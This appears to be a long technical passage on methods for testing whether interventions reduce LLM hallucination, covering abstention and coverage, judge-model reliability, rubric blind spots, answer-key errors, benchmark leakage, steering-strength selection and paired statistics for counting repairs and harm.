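Chuang and colleagues' 2023 results for DoLa show why the open-ended version of TruthfulQA needs separate scores for truth and informativeness. The models are long out of date, but the same problem can affect any test that counts abstentions as true. These are the results for LLaMA-33B, in per cent of answers.

| | Ordinary decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| True | 62.5 | 56.4 |
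| Informative | 69.0 | 92.4 |
| True and informative | 31.7 | 49.1 |
| "I have no comment" | 38.1 | 8.2 |

DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 17 points, but the share of false answers also rose, from 37.5% to 43.6%. With ordinary decoding, much of the model's truth score came from answering "I have no comment". With DoLa, it attempted most of those questions and got some of them wrong. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, the baseline had no comment, while the model with DoLa replied that they make it harder to hide, which the judge marked as informative but false.

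If we count a question as answered when the response is informative, DoLa raised coverage from 69% to 92%. Selective error fell from 54% (37.3 / 69.0) to 47% (43.3 / 92.4), while joint error rose from 37% to 43%. DoLa's answers were more often right, but it answered so many more questions that users would see more false answers. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

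The result for the smaller LLaMA-7B is easier to interpret because the model rarely declined to comment even without DoLa (2.9% of the time). Its truth score rose from 30.4% to 42.1%, so false answers became less common. Chuang and colleagues write that DoLa consistently improved truth scores, but this is true for only three of the four model sizes they tested. The exception is LLaMA-33B.

Chuang and colleagues also tried contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that are much more probable under a large model than under a small one. It raised LLaMA-33B's truth score to 81.5%, far above DoLa's, but only 45% of the answers were informative, and 62.7% were "I have no comment". The prompt mentioned that reply as an option. They suspect that the large model was better at following instructions than the small one, so contrasting the two made it use the reply more often.

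### Grading that rewards guessing or refusing

Abstaining can distort a hallucination score, but using accuracy instead introduces the opposite bias because it rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks in 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth, WildBench, gave at most partial credit.

This affects which methods developers adopt, because a method that removes errors often removes some right answers too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, using four leading models of late 2025 and SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. Each model answered each question twice, independently, then judged whether the answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

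The table shows the shares of right and wrong answers before and after this check. The figures for wrong answers and selective errors are calculated from the published scores, so they are accurate to within about one or two percentage points.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 47% → 25% |
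| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 45% → 37% |

Selective error fell for every model, so the check worked much better than random withholding. For GPT-5, it removed about 30 wrong answers and seven right ones per 100 questions. But accuracy also fell for every model, so a developer who judged the method by accuracy would reject it.

One fix is to subtract points for wrong answers, but a large penalty rewards models for declining to answer. The next table shows scores for the three invented models from the 1,000-question example and a fourth that always declines. Each score is one point per right answer minus a penalty for each wrong one.

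| Penalty | Baseline | Random | Discerning | Always declines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 200 | 100 | 300 | 0 |
| 3 points | −400 | −200 | 100 | 0 |
| 9 points | −2,200 | −1,100 | −500 | 0 |

With a penalty of 9, the model that always declines scores highest. Random withholding also appears to be an improvement at penalties of 3 and 9, because halving the number of answers halves a negative score. This could also happen with real models. In the SimpleQA experiment, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9 without the consistency check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. An improvement under a heavy penalty may therefore only mean that the model answers fewer questions.

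### Separating better judgement from more caution

Researchers have proposed several ways to find out whether a model is abstaining on the right questions.

#### Mixing answerable and unanswerable questions

If a test mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, a model can't do well by always answering or always abstaining. Jung and Gonen's comparison of invented names with common real concepts is a test of this kind. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is much broader, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions built from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out necessary information, such as a dog's weight when the question is how much prednisone to give it at 5 mg per kilogram.

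To make matched pairs from mathematics problems, Kirichenko and colleagues kept the original problem and added a copy with everything before the final question removed. The baker problem from the last section would become just "How many rolls does each friend get?" A judge model decides whether each reply abstains, and the main scores are:

recall = unanswerable questions on which the model abstains / all unanswerable questions

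precision = unanswerable questions on which the model abstains / all questions on which it abstains

A model that always abstains has an abstention recall of 100%. Its precision is 50% if half the questions are unanswerable, but 90% if nine in ten are. The share of answerable questions that a model wrongly declines doesn't depend on the proportion of unanswerable questions, so it is easier to compare across benchmarks.

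The 20 models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested, all from 2025 or earlier, had almost perfect recall on one set of questions with no known answer and close to zero recall on a set of medical questions that lacked key details. Model size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 did about as well with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

Training two models to reason made them worse at abstaining. They abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. One of them, s1.1, also became more accurate on answerable problems, so a test of accuracy alone would have shown only the improvement. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy further, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubts in their reasoning that were missing from their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports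 that reasoning models internally register that a problem has no solution but don't abstain.

A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall without a significant loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it made the models better at reasoning about uncertainty. Their judge matched human labels on only 88% of a sample, so small differences in recall may reflect judging errors.

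Recognizing unanswerable questions is also different from recognizing one's own mistakes. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), classifiers trained on the internal states of five models (2 to 14 billion parameters) distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly (AUC 0.97 to 0.99), but the same signal barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. An intervention that used this signal could do very well on AbstentionBench while barely reducing ordinary factual errors.

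The paper therefore proposes a separate limit for each of the two failures. The limits were 15% for answering unanswerable questions and 50% for giving wrong answers to answerable ones. With a separate threshold for each failure, an 8-billion-parameter model met both limits and kept 75% of its correct answers. With a single confidence threshold, it kept only 31%.

#### Stating the penalty

Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the scoring rule in the prompt, so that the model can guess or abstain accordingly. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, guessing raises the expected score when the probability of being right is above *L* / (1 + *L*), so penalties of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. A good model can then do well under every rule by changing how often it abstains, instead of having to fit one unstated rule.

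Stating the scoring rule in the prompt helped in the SimpleQA experiment. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5's average score per question was 0.05 when the prompt didn't mention the penalty and 0.18 when the prompt expressed it as half credit for abstaining. All four models abstained more at higher confidence thresholds. With the rule stated, the consistency check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero, where the researchers changed the check to choose the better of two answers instead of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely specify a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so these scores may not predict behaviour in ordinary use.

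Smaller models seem to respond mainly to the prompt's wording. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, they declined an average of 20% of the questions. Adding one line that told them to reply with only their answer or "I abstain" raised the average to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

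Without the line, models abstained 5.5 points less often at the higher threshold, although the rule requires them to abstain more. Some models declined a question at one threshold but answered it at a stricter one. Even when Moon told the models how likely their answer was to be right, they barely took the threshold into account. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) likewise reports that models kept giving wrong answers when the stated penalty for an error far exceeded the reward for being right.

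Moon's result implies that before-and-after tests of any intervention need the same wording about abstention in both prompts. If the new prompt offers "I abstain" as a reply and the baseline prompt doesn't, that line could account for the whole drop in hallucination.

#### Comparing at equal coverage

The third remedy is to compare the intervention and the baseline when they answer the same number of questions. This requires a confidence score for each of the baseline's answers. The tester withholds the answers with the lowest scores until the baseline's coverage matches the intervention's, then compares selective error.

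In the 1,000-question example, the discerning intervention leaves 500 answers, so the tester would keep the 500 most confident of the baseline's 800 answers. If 120 of these are wrong, the baseline's selective error is 24%, and the intervention's advantage shrinks from 17.5 points to 4. A confidence threshold would have achieved most of the improvement without changing the model.

A tester can also examine the answers that a model withholds. Moon, for instance, told each model never to abstain, graded the answers, and checked how many correct ones the model had withheld when it was allowed to abstain. In the invented example, 37.5% of the answers withheld at random were wrong, compared with 67% of those withheld by the discerning intervention. However, a model may give a different answer when it has to guess, and Moon found that such changes affected the results.

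Zhang and colleagues used both ideas to study TruthRL, the training method that penalizes errors but not abstentions. They trained three open models with it and tested each on three sets of factual questions. At equal coverage, the trained models had a lower selective error on average than the original models did with a confidence threshold.

The withheld answers suggest that training did not teach the TruthRL models to choose when to abstain any better than a good confidence measure does. Of the questions that the TruthRL models declined, the original models had answered 84.3% incorrectly. When the original models withheld answers based on token probabilities, only 59.5% of the withheld answers were wrong, but this rose to 84.6% with a better confidence measure, which samples several answers and checks how far they agree in meaning. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from answering more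 questions correctly.

Zhang and colleagues then trained models only to answer correctly and used a separate confidence score to decide which answers to withhold. At equal coverage, these models' selective error was 1.5 percentage points lower on average than that of the TruthRL models, and they did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage is small, but developers can also choose the coverage by adjusting the confidence threshold. TruthRL's coverage barely changed even when the researchers retrained it with different rewards for abstaining.

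## How far can the scores themselves be trusted?

A before-and-after test uses the same questions, answer key and grader for the baseline and the intervention, so a measurement fault that affects both equally partly cancels out in the comparison. It doesn't cancel out if it depends on something the intervention changes, such as how long the answers are, how confident they sound or how recent their facts are.

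### What the grader counts as a hallucination

In many benchmarks, a grader compares the model's reply with a short reference answer. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that graders may apply either of two rules. Under *reference faithfulness*, a reply is a hallucination if it contains any claim that the reference answer doesn't support. Under *factual correctness*, it is a hallucination only if it contradicts the reference or includes a specific detail that is false.

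Suppose the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference answer is "Paris". Both rules flag "Lyon" and "Paris, founded in 1887". They give different results for "Paris, which lies on the Seine", because the extra detail is true but isn't in the reference.

To see how much this matters, Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers from three small open models to questions from TruthfulQA and two other question sets. One person labelled all 900 for factual correctness, looking things up when the reference wasn't enough. A second person labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 90% of those.

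GPT-5-mini then labelled the 900 answers four times, using a short and a detailed version of the instructions for each rule. Switching the rule changed 29.6% of the labels with the short instructions and 34.2% with the detailed ones. Switching between short and detailed instructions for the same rule changed only 4.3% to 9.9%. Of the 499 answers that the human annotator had passed, GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 266 with the short reference-faithfulness instructions and 60 with the short factual-correctness instructions.

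This fault biases a comparison if the intervention changes the length of answers. Valjakka and colleagues took 138 answers that both annotators considered free of hallucination and had a model delete everything except the core answer, which cut the average length from 48 words to 16. Under reference faithfulness, GPT-5-mini flagged 52.9% of the full answers but only 23.2% of the shortened ones. An intervention that only shortened these answers would therefore appear to more than halve the hallucination rate, and retrieval that added accurate background would appear to raise it.

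Factual correctness scores favor models that decline to answer, because "I am not sure" never counts as a hallucination. Testers who use these scores also need to report coverage, the share of questions the model answers.

Some researchers avoid a judge model and measure how many words the reply shares with the reference, often with a score called ROUGE-L. Several earlier papers counted an answer as correct if it scored above 0.3 or 0.5. In this experiment, the thresholds that best matched the human labels were between 0.03 and 0.07, with the lowest for Mistral 7B, whose answers were longer. Even at its best threshold, ROUGE-L missed 83 of Mistral's 153 hallucinated answers. A fixed threshold will also tend to favour whichever version writes shorter answers.

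### Checking the judge against people

A judge model typically receives the question, the reference answer, the reply and a set of instructions, and returns a label. To validate it, testers have people label a sample of the same replies and measure the agreement. Simple percentages can be misleading here, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

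Under reference faithfulness, for example, GPT-5.4 flagged 99% of Mistral 7B's answers, while the human annotator flagged 51%. The two agreed on 52% of the answers, but flagging at random at those rates would produce about 51% agreement (0.99 × 0.51 + 0.01 × 0.49), so kappa is only 0.02. Under factual correctness, kappa is 0.62. The two human annotators had a kappa of 0.81 on the sample they both labelled.

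The next table shows the hallucination rate (% of answers) that each labeller would report for the three models. The judges' rates are calculated from the published error counts.

| Labeller | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 38.0 | 44.7 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.4, reference faithfulness | 79.3 | 81.0 | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.4, factual correctness | 37.7 | 47.0 | 58.7 |
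| Claude Opus 4.7, reference faithfulness | 44.7 | 48.3 | 54.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, factual correctness | 35.7 | 44.3 | 52.3 |
| Llama 3 8B, factual correctness | 22.3 | 20.7 | 12.7 |

Claude Opus 4.7 came fairly close to the human labels even with the wrong instructions, while GPT-5.4 followed them literally. Llama 3 8B missed 117 of Mistral 7B's 153 hallucinated answers, which reversed the ranking and made Mistral 7B, the worst model, appear to be the best. Llama 3 8B had already passed a test of whether it could follow the instructions on six simple cases, so a few easy examples are not enough to validate a judge.

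Judges are also less reliable on longer answers. When judging factual correctness, the three best judges disagreed with the human annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. So if an intervention makes answers longer, its score will be less reliable than the baseline's.

### What a biased judge does to a comparison

Let *s* be the share of right answers that the judge marks as right, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it marks as right. Then

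reported accuracy = *s* × true accuracy + *f* × (1 − true accuracy)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3. Its scores are too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above. As with the imperfect labels for hallucinated entities, real gains look smaller than they are. The judge shrinks every difference by the same factor, *s* − *f* = 0.6, but it doesn't reverse any. A tester who estimates *s* and *f* from a sample labelled by people can undo the distortion:

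true accuracy = (reported accuracy − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

All this assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for both versions of the model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this may not hold, which makes comparing two models more fragile than scoring one. Suppose an intervention leaves true accuracy at 70% but makes the model sound more confident, so the judge accepts 45% of its wrong answers instead of 30%. Reported accuracy rises from 72% to 76.5%, a false gain of 4.5 points. Correcting both scores with the baseline's error rates increases the false gain to 7.5 points. The tester therefore needs human labels for answers from both versions.

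Many of those labels are needed. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports experiments on estimating how often one model's answers beat another's. Judges' error rates varied widely between pairs of models, and the simple correction above left too much uncertainty to be useful. More elaborate methods did better, but their 95% confidence intervals still averaged about ±14 percentage points, so a small improvement would be hard to detect.

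Judges can do much better on easier tasks. Bang and colleagues found that their HalluLens judge was 95.6% accurate at marking short answers and 96.7% at recognizing abstentions, and that it agreed with people 94.8% of the time on whether a model had accepted an invented name. But an overall accuracy figure doesn't show how the errors affect each version's score. If the judge marks 4.4% of each version's answers wrongly, the reported gap in accuracy could be off by almost nine points in the worst case, where all the errors raise one version's score and lower the other's. Usually many of the errors would cancel out.

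### Errors that a rubric doesn't cover

For open-ended questions, benchmark builders often replace the reference answer with a rubric, a list of what a good answer should or shouldn't do. In HealthBench, a set of health conversations, doctors wrote a rubric for each conversation and assigned points to each item. A judge model checks the items one by one.

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether serious medical errors lower such scores. OpenAI's o3 model answered the questions, and another model inserted one error into each answer, changing as little else as possible. The errors were of 13 types, including wrong doses, missed drug interactions and invented studies. Automatic checks discarded unsuitable edits, and a judge model then scored the original and altered answers with the same rubric.

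Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 of the pairs. In 80% of their reviews, they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment, though the two reviewers of each pair agreed only 69% of the time.

| Benchmark | Pairs of answers | Original scored higher | Same score | Altered answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
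| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

On every benchmark, the error most often left the score unchanged. HealthBench Professional did worst, probably in part because its rubrics average about two items per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench.

Results depended heavily on the type of error. On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher in 73% of cases where the altered answer told someone who needed medical attention to wait, in 61% of cases with a wrong treatment, and in only 20% of cases with a wrong dose. For fabricated evidence, such as a nonexistent study, the original scored higher 19% of the time and the altered answer 16%, so the rubrics were almost useless for detecting this kind of entity hallucination. A doctor writing a rubric can anticipate that a good answer should send the patient to hospital, but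 can't list every study that a model might invent.

This blind spot usually affects the baseline and the intervention alike, but it hides real changes rather than just shrinking them. The score would change little whether an intervention eliminated wrong doses or introduced them. The baseline and the intervention are affected differently when the intervention trains a model on rubric scores, because the model learns to satisfy the listed items and may neglect everything else. Farrow and colleagues cite evidence that such training makes answers more complete but less factually accurate.

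They also tried two remedies. The first, adding rubric items for the 13 error types, caught 91% of the fabricated evidence, but the judge also flagged real studies, especially those published after its training data ended. That mistake would penalize an intervention that used web search to find recent research. The second was a simplified version of SAFE, the claim checker that searches the web. In 380 pairs with tied scores, it flagged about 78% of the inserted errors but also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been right.

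In its version of a benchmark of legal tasks, Artificial Analysis has judges mark each piece of work against a rubric and check it against the source documents. Work with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it satisfies every item in the rubric.

### Outdated answer keys

An answer key can be wrong even if the grader applies it perfectly. TruthfulQA includes a question about which Asian countries have legal weed, and the reference answer is that recreational use is illegal in all of them. Bang and colleagues point out that Thailand decriminalized cannabis after the benchmark came out, then reversed the policy. The question also doesn't mention recreational use, so a reply about medical cannabis could be right.

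Outdated answer keys tend to favour the baseline over retrieval. When Thailand's law had changed but the key had not, a model answering from old training data would have matched the key, while the same model with web search could have found the new law and been marked wrong. A model trained further on recent documents could lose points in the same way.

Other answer keys are too blunt to credit a correct reply that adds context. The reference answer to the question of who said "Sometimes a cigar is just a cigar" is that nobody knows. Llama 3.1 models replied that people often attribute the line to Sigmund Freud but that there is no solid evidence he said it, and the benchmark's scoring marked this wrong. Such errors cancel out if the model gives the same reply with and without the intervention, but not if the intervention makes it more or less likely to add such context.

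When a model is already very accurate, even a few random mistakes in the answer key can make a percentage reduction in its errors look much smaller. Bang and colleagues found that 97.2% of their automatically generated reference answers were correct. Suppose 3% of a key is wrong, and an intervention halves a model's true error rate from 4% to 2%. The reported error rate falls only from about 6.9% to 4.9%, a reduction of 28%, because most of the remaining reported errors are right answers that conflict with the key.

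### Leaked questions

Benchmark questions often end up on the web and then in training data. If a model has already learned the answers, the baseline and the intervention both benefit, so the comparison is still fair but there is less room to improve. The intervention gains an unfair advantage if it involves further training on the questions, or a web search that finds a page listing the answers.

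One defence is to write new questions for each test. For one part of HalluLens, a model writes 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages, with a fixed mix of prominent and obscure pages to keep the difficulty steady. Across three versions of the test, scores had an average standard deviation of about one percentage point. That is stable enough for most purposes, but a tester should still use the same version for the baseline and the intervention, because differences between question sets could be mistaken for a small effect of the intervention.

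Another defence is to keep most of the questions private, as Artificial Analysis does with AA-Omniscience. The comparison of public and private questions in version 1.1 also tests for leaks, because models trained on the public questions should do better on those than on the private ones. Average net scores were very slightly lower on the public questions, so there is no sign of widespread leakage. But an average over 86 models can't rule out leakage for any one of them, so someone testing a newly trained model should check whether its gain is much larger on the public questions.

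### Questions that have become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when models do so well that it can no longer distinguish between them. Saturation affects both versions of a model and makes real improvements look smaller. Removing the saturated questions, as in version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, lowers most scores without any change in the models.

A hypothetical example shows how such a revision affects a comparison. On the original 100 questions, the intervention corrects four of the baseline's wrong answers. The revision then removes 40 questions that both versions answer correctly.

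| | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 100 questions | 60 | 25 | 15 | 35 |
| Intervention, 100 questions | 64 | 21 | 15 | 43 |
| Baseline, 60 questions | 20 | 25 | 15 | −8 |
| Intervention, 60 questions | 24 | 21 | 15 | 5 |

The same four corrections add 8 points on the old set and 13 on the new one. But if a tester took the baseline's score from an old leaderboard and ran the intervention on the revised questions, the net score would appear to fall from 35 to 5.

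How the builders choose which questions to drop can also bias the result. If they keep only questions the baseline got wrong, the baseline's score starts at zero and the intervention can't lower it. Some of those errors will have been bad luck, so rerunning the unchanged model would probably also produce an "improvement". The builders can avoid this by using a range of other models to select the questions before testing either version.

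## How should an intervention be tested on all three kinds of benchmark at once?

To test whether a steering method reduces hallucination, a tester can run a model with and without it on benchmarks of factual accuracy, entity hallucination and reasoning consistency. The results support a single claim about the method only if the tester uses the same version of it on every benchmark and changes nothing else about the model.

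### The procedure

1. Fix the model version, prompts, decoding settings, answer keys and judge, and use the same ones for the baseline and the intervention.
2. Before seeing any results, choose the benchmarks, the main score for each, and the largest acceptable loss of general ability.
3. Choose the intervention's settings, such as the steering strength, on questions that are not in the final test.
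4. Freeze those settings and use them on every benchmark.
5. Run the baseline and the intervention on the same questions.
6. Report each benchmark separately, along with coverage, general ability and cost.

The amount of computation matters because a method that drafts, searches and redrafts may do better simply by using more of it. Huang recommends reporting the extra model calls and tokens and, where possible, comparing methods that take about the same time. A baseline could use the same amount of computation to answer several times and take a majority vote.

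#### Choosing the strength

The strength of steering has to be chosen carefully, because weak steering does little and strong steering can damage the model's writing. A tester who tries twenty strengths on the final test and reports the best result will probably overstate the gain, since part of that result will be luck. To avoid this, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, used 70% of their data for training, 10% for validation (comparing settings) and 20% for the final test.

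Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, went further and limited how much steering could reduce general accuracy. The method steered models along the average difference between their internal states on examples with and without a behaviour. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including hallucination, making 56 combinations. For each combination, Raj used validation data to choose a layer and then a strength. A strength qualified only if accuracy on each of three general tests stayed within a set limit, and a strength of zero was always allowed. Raj then tested the chosen settings, unchanged, on new questions.

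The steering effects averaged 12.5 points on the validation questions and 12.4 on the new ones, but general ability held up less well. When the limit on lost general ability was one percentage point, 24 combinations had a usable strength, but only nine of them kept both the steering effect and general ability on the new questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 did. Some of the failures may reflect statistical uncertainty rather than real damage, because Raj required the lower end of each 95% confidence interval to stay within the limit.

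Even the three-point limit protected only the abilities that Raj had included in it. Scores on the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, which was not among the three general tests, fell by an average of 10 points. That test had only 64 questions, so most of the individual drops could be chance, but the average drop is a good reason to test abilities that played no part in choosing the strength.

Raj tuned the steering on questions with two answer options, but its effect on hallucination did not carry over to free writing. On a scale from 0 to 4, a judge model gave the unsteered answers an average hallucination score of 1.86. Steering in either direction raised the score to about 2.08, although one direction was meant to lower it. Simhi and colleagues had also found that the answer to which a model assigns a higher probability poorly predicts what it will write. The final test should therefore include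 written answers, even if the tester used multiple choice to pick the steering strength.

Some researchers tune a method separately for each dataset. This shows what the method can do on each one, but a user who has to pick a single setting may not get all of those gains.

It also helps to test a fake version of the intervention. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports that steering did not reduce medical hallucinations. Its controls were random neurons, unrelated directions and a steering strength of zero. In Raj's experiments, random directions of the same size as the real ones had almost no effect on the target behaviours, which is good evidence that the real directions mattered.

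#### Trade-off curves

Comparing two methods at one strength each can be misleading. Suppose method A gets 60% on a truthfulness test and 70% on general ability, while method B gets 64% and 66%. It isn't clear which is better, but if a stronger setting of A gets 65% and 66%, A is more truthful than B at the same level of general ability. Plotting truthfulness against general ability for each method at many strengths makes such comparisons easy.

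Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used curves like this to evaluate Steer2Edit, a method that turns steering directions into permanent changes to a model's weights. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA and general ability with the average score on arithmetic, programming and common-sense questions. They report that, at matched general ability, Steer2Edit beat the best steering method by 9.8% on truthfulness. However, their truthfulness score is the share of questions on which the model assigns a higher probability to the true answer than to a false one, so it has the weakness that Simhi and colleagues identified.

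A tester who draws a curve still needs step 3. If they draw it from the final test results and then pick the best-looking point, luck will inflate that point's score.

### Counting repairs and harm

Because both versions answer the same questions, each question falls into one of four groups.

| | Right with the intervention | Wrong with the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Right at baseline | n11 | n10 |
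| Wrong at baseline | n01 | n00 |

With *N* questions in all, Huang defines

net change = (n01 − n10) / N

repair rate = n01 / (n00 + n01)

harm rate = n10 / (n10 + n11)

The repair rate is the share of previously wrong answers that the intervention corrects, and the harm rate is the share of previously right answers that it spoils. To check whether the net change could be chance, testers can calculate

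paired test statistic = (n01 − n10) / √(n01 + n10)

This is a version of McNemar's test, which ignores the questions on which nothing changed. If the intervention has no overall effect, the remaining answers are equally likely to change in either direction, and the statistic will fall between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time.

Two invented interventions, Rough and Gentle, show why the net change is not enough. Each starts from a baseline that gets 500 of 1,000 questions right.

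| | Rough | Gentle |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right (n01) | 80 | 30 |
| Right, then wrong (n10) | 50 | 0 |
| Right both times (n11) | 450 | 500 |
| Wrong both times (n00) | 420 | 470 |
| Net change | +3 points | +3 points |
| Repair rate | 16% | 6% |
| Harm rate | 10% | 0% |
| Paired test statistic | 2.6 | 5.5 |

Gentle and Rough both raise accuracy from 50% to 53%. Gentle is the safer choice for anyone who already relies on the model, because every answer that was right stays right. Rough may interest a researcher more, since it fixes 80 errors. If a detector could identify the wrong answers and Rough were applied only to those, it would gain 8 points instead of 3. Gentle's higher statistic indicates stronger evidence of a gain, though the two gains are the same size.

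The rates also help to predict what would happen with a more accurate model. If *a* is the baseline accuracy,

net change = repair rate × (1 − a) − harm rate × a

If baseline accuracy were 80% and the rates stayed the same, there would be fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. Gentle would still gain 1.2 points, but Rough would lose 4.8. The rates may well differ between models, so these figures are only approximate.

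When few answers change, testers should use an exact version of the test. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example in which a method fixes eight of 20 answers and breaks one. The statistic is 2.3, which suggests that a result this extreme would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The exact test treats the nine changes as fair coin tosses and gives 3.9%.

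#### Changes that the intervention didn't cause

Some answers would change between runs even without an intervention. A tester can measure this variation by running the baseline twice and comparing the results. If 45 of the 500 right answers become wrong in the second run, most of the 50 answers that changed from right to wrong under Rough may be ordinary variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, on two samples from the same model.

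#### Abstentions and rewritten claims

A benchmark that scores answers only as right or wrong has to count an abstention as one or the other. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) avoids this by sorting medical answers into safe, uncertain and erroneous. The intervention changed 25% of the erroneous answers to safe or uncertain ones, but only 12.6% to safe ones, so about half of the apparent improvement came from answers that became uncertain. The report also measures harm through "safe regression", in which safe answers stop being safe.

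For long answers, testers can count repairs and harm claim by claim. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that rewrites an answer until a checker no longer rejects its claims. Of the 76 refuted claims still counted in the final answers, 49 were real errors, and 17 of those came from the corrections. The other 27 had been right until the system wrongly rejected and rewrote them, so a test of the first drafts alone would have missed them.

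#### PCNET's corruption and preservation rates

*Hallucination as an Anomaly* (Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues, 2026) reports measures much like the harm rate. Its detector, PCNET, flags unusual internal states while a model generates text. When it flags one, a second component compares the model's most likely next tokens and avoids those that would lead to another unusual state.

The paper defines *corruption* as the share of originally correct answers that get worse when the correction applies to every token, and *preservation* as the share of correct answers that survive when the detector decides where to apply it. Corruption averaged 53.7% and preservation 79.3%. The 53.7% is the harm rate without the detector, although the abstract presents it as a reduction achieved by the method. If preservation covers all of the originally correct answers, the harm rate with the detector was 20.7%.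 Corruption and preservation both varied widely, with standard deviations of about 25 points.

A harm rate of 20.7% is easier to accept in this experiment than in many real uses. Nielsen and colleagues tested correction on 150 right answers and 150 wrong ones, so baseline accuracy was 50% by design, and any repair rate above 20.7% would raise it. If a model is right 90% of the time, the same harm rate would turn almost 19 of every 100 answers from right to wrong. Only 10 would need repair, so accuracy would fall even if the method fixed all of them.

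In the reported results, the detector intervened on 41% to 78% of prompts, depending on the model. This rate helps estimate the extra computation required, since each flagged token means evaluating eight candidates.

### How many questions are enough?

A benchmark is a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, so its score has a margin of error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for questions marked right or wrong. With accuracy *p* on *N* independent questions,

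95% margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / N)

At 60% accuracy on 229 questions, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 229), or about 6 points. The model's accuracy on a much larger set of similar questions could plausibly be from 54% to 66%, so a rise from 60% to 63% is weak evidence of improvement if the two scores come from different sets of questions.

Using the same questions helps because only the changed answers add uncertainty to the comparison. On 229 questions, a 3-point gain means a net gain of seven correct answers. If 18 answers improve and 11 get worse, the paired statistic is only 1.3, so the gain could easily be chance. If seven improve and none get worse, the statistic is 2.6, which would usually count as significant, but *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) cautions that such a result can depend on a few questions.

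The number of questions needed therefore depends on how many answers the intervention changes. For an 80% chance of detecting a net gain *d* when a share *c* of the answers changes, Miller's formula becomes

N ≈ 7.85 × (c − d²) / d²

A tester needs about 1,100 questions to detect a 3-point gain from Rough, which changes 13% of the answers, but about 250 to detect the same gain from Gentle, which changes 3%. Miller suggests at least 1,000 questions for new benchmarks.

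Asking each question several times and averaging the scores also reduces noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes noise from the choice of questions from noise in a model's answers, and finds that noise in the answers is usually larger in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired comparison can typically detect a difference between two models only if it is at least 11 points. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4. Miller advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls how freely a model picks less likely tokens) to make answers less random, because this can change the model's average score and even increase the noise from the choice of questions.

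All of these formulas assume that the questions are independent. Ten rewordings of one question are not independent, and neither are thirty claims from one biography. Miller found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. A tester can account for it by treating each question with all its rewordings, or each biography with all its claims, as a single unit. This matters most for reasoning consistency benchmarks, since many of them use rewordings.

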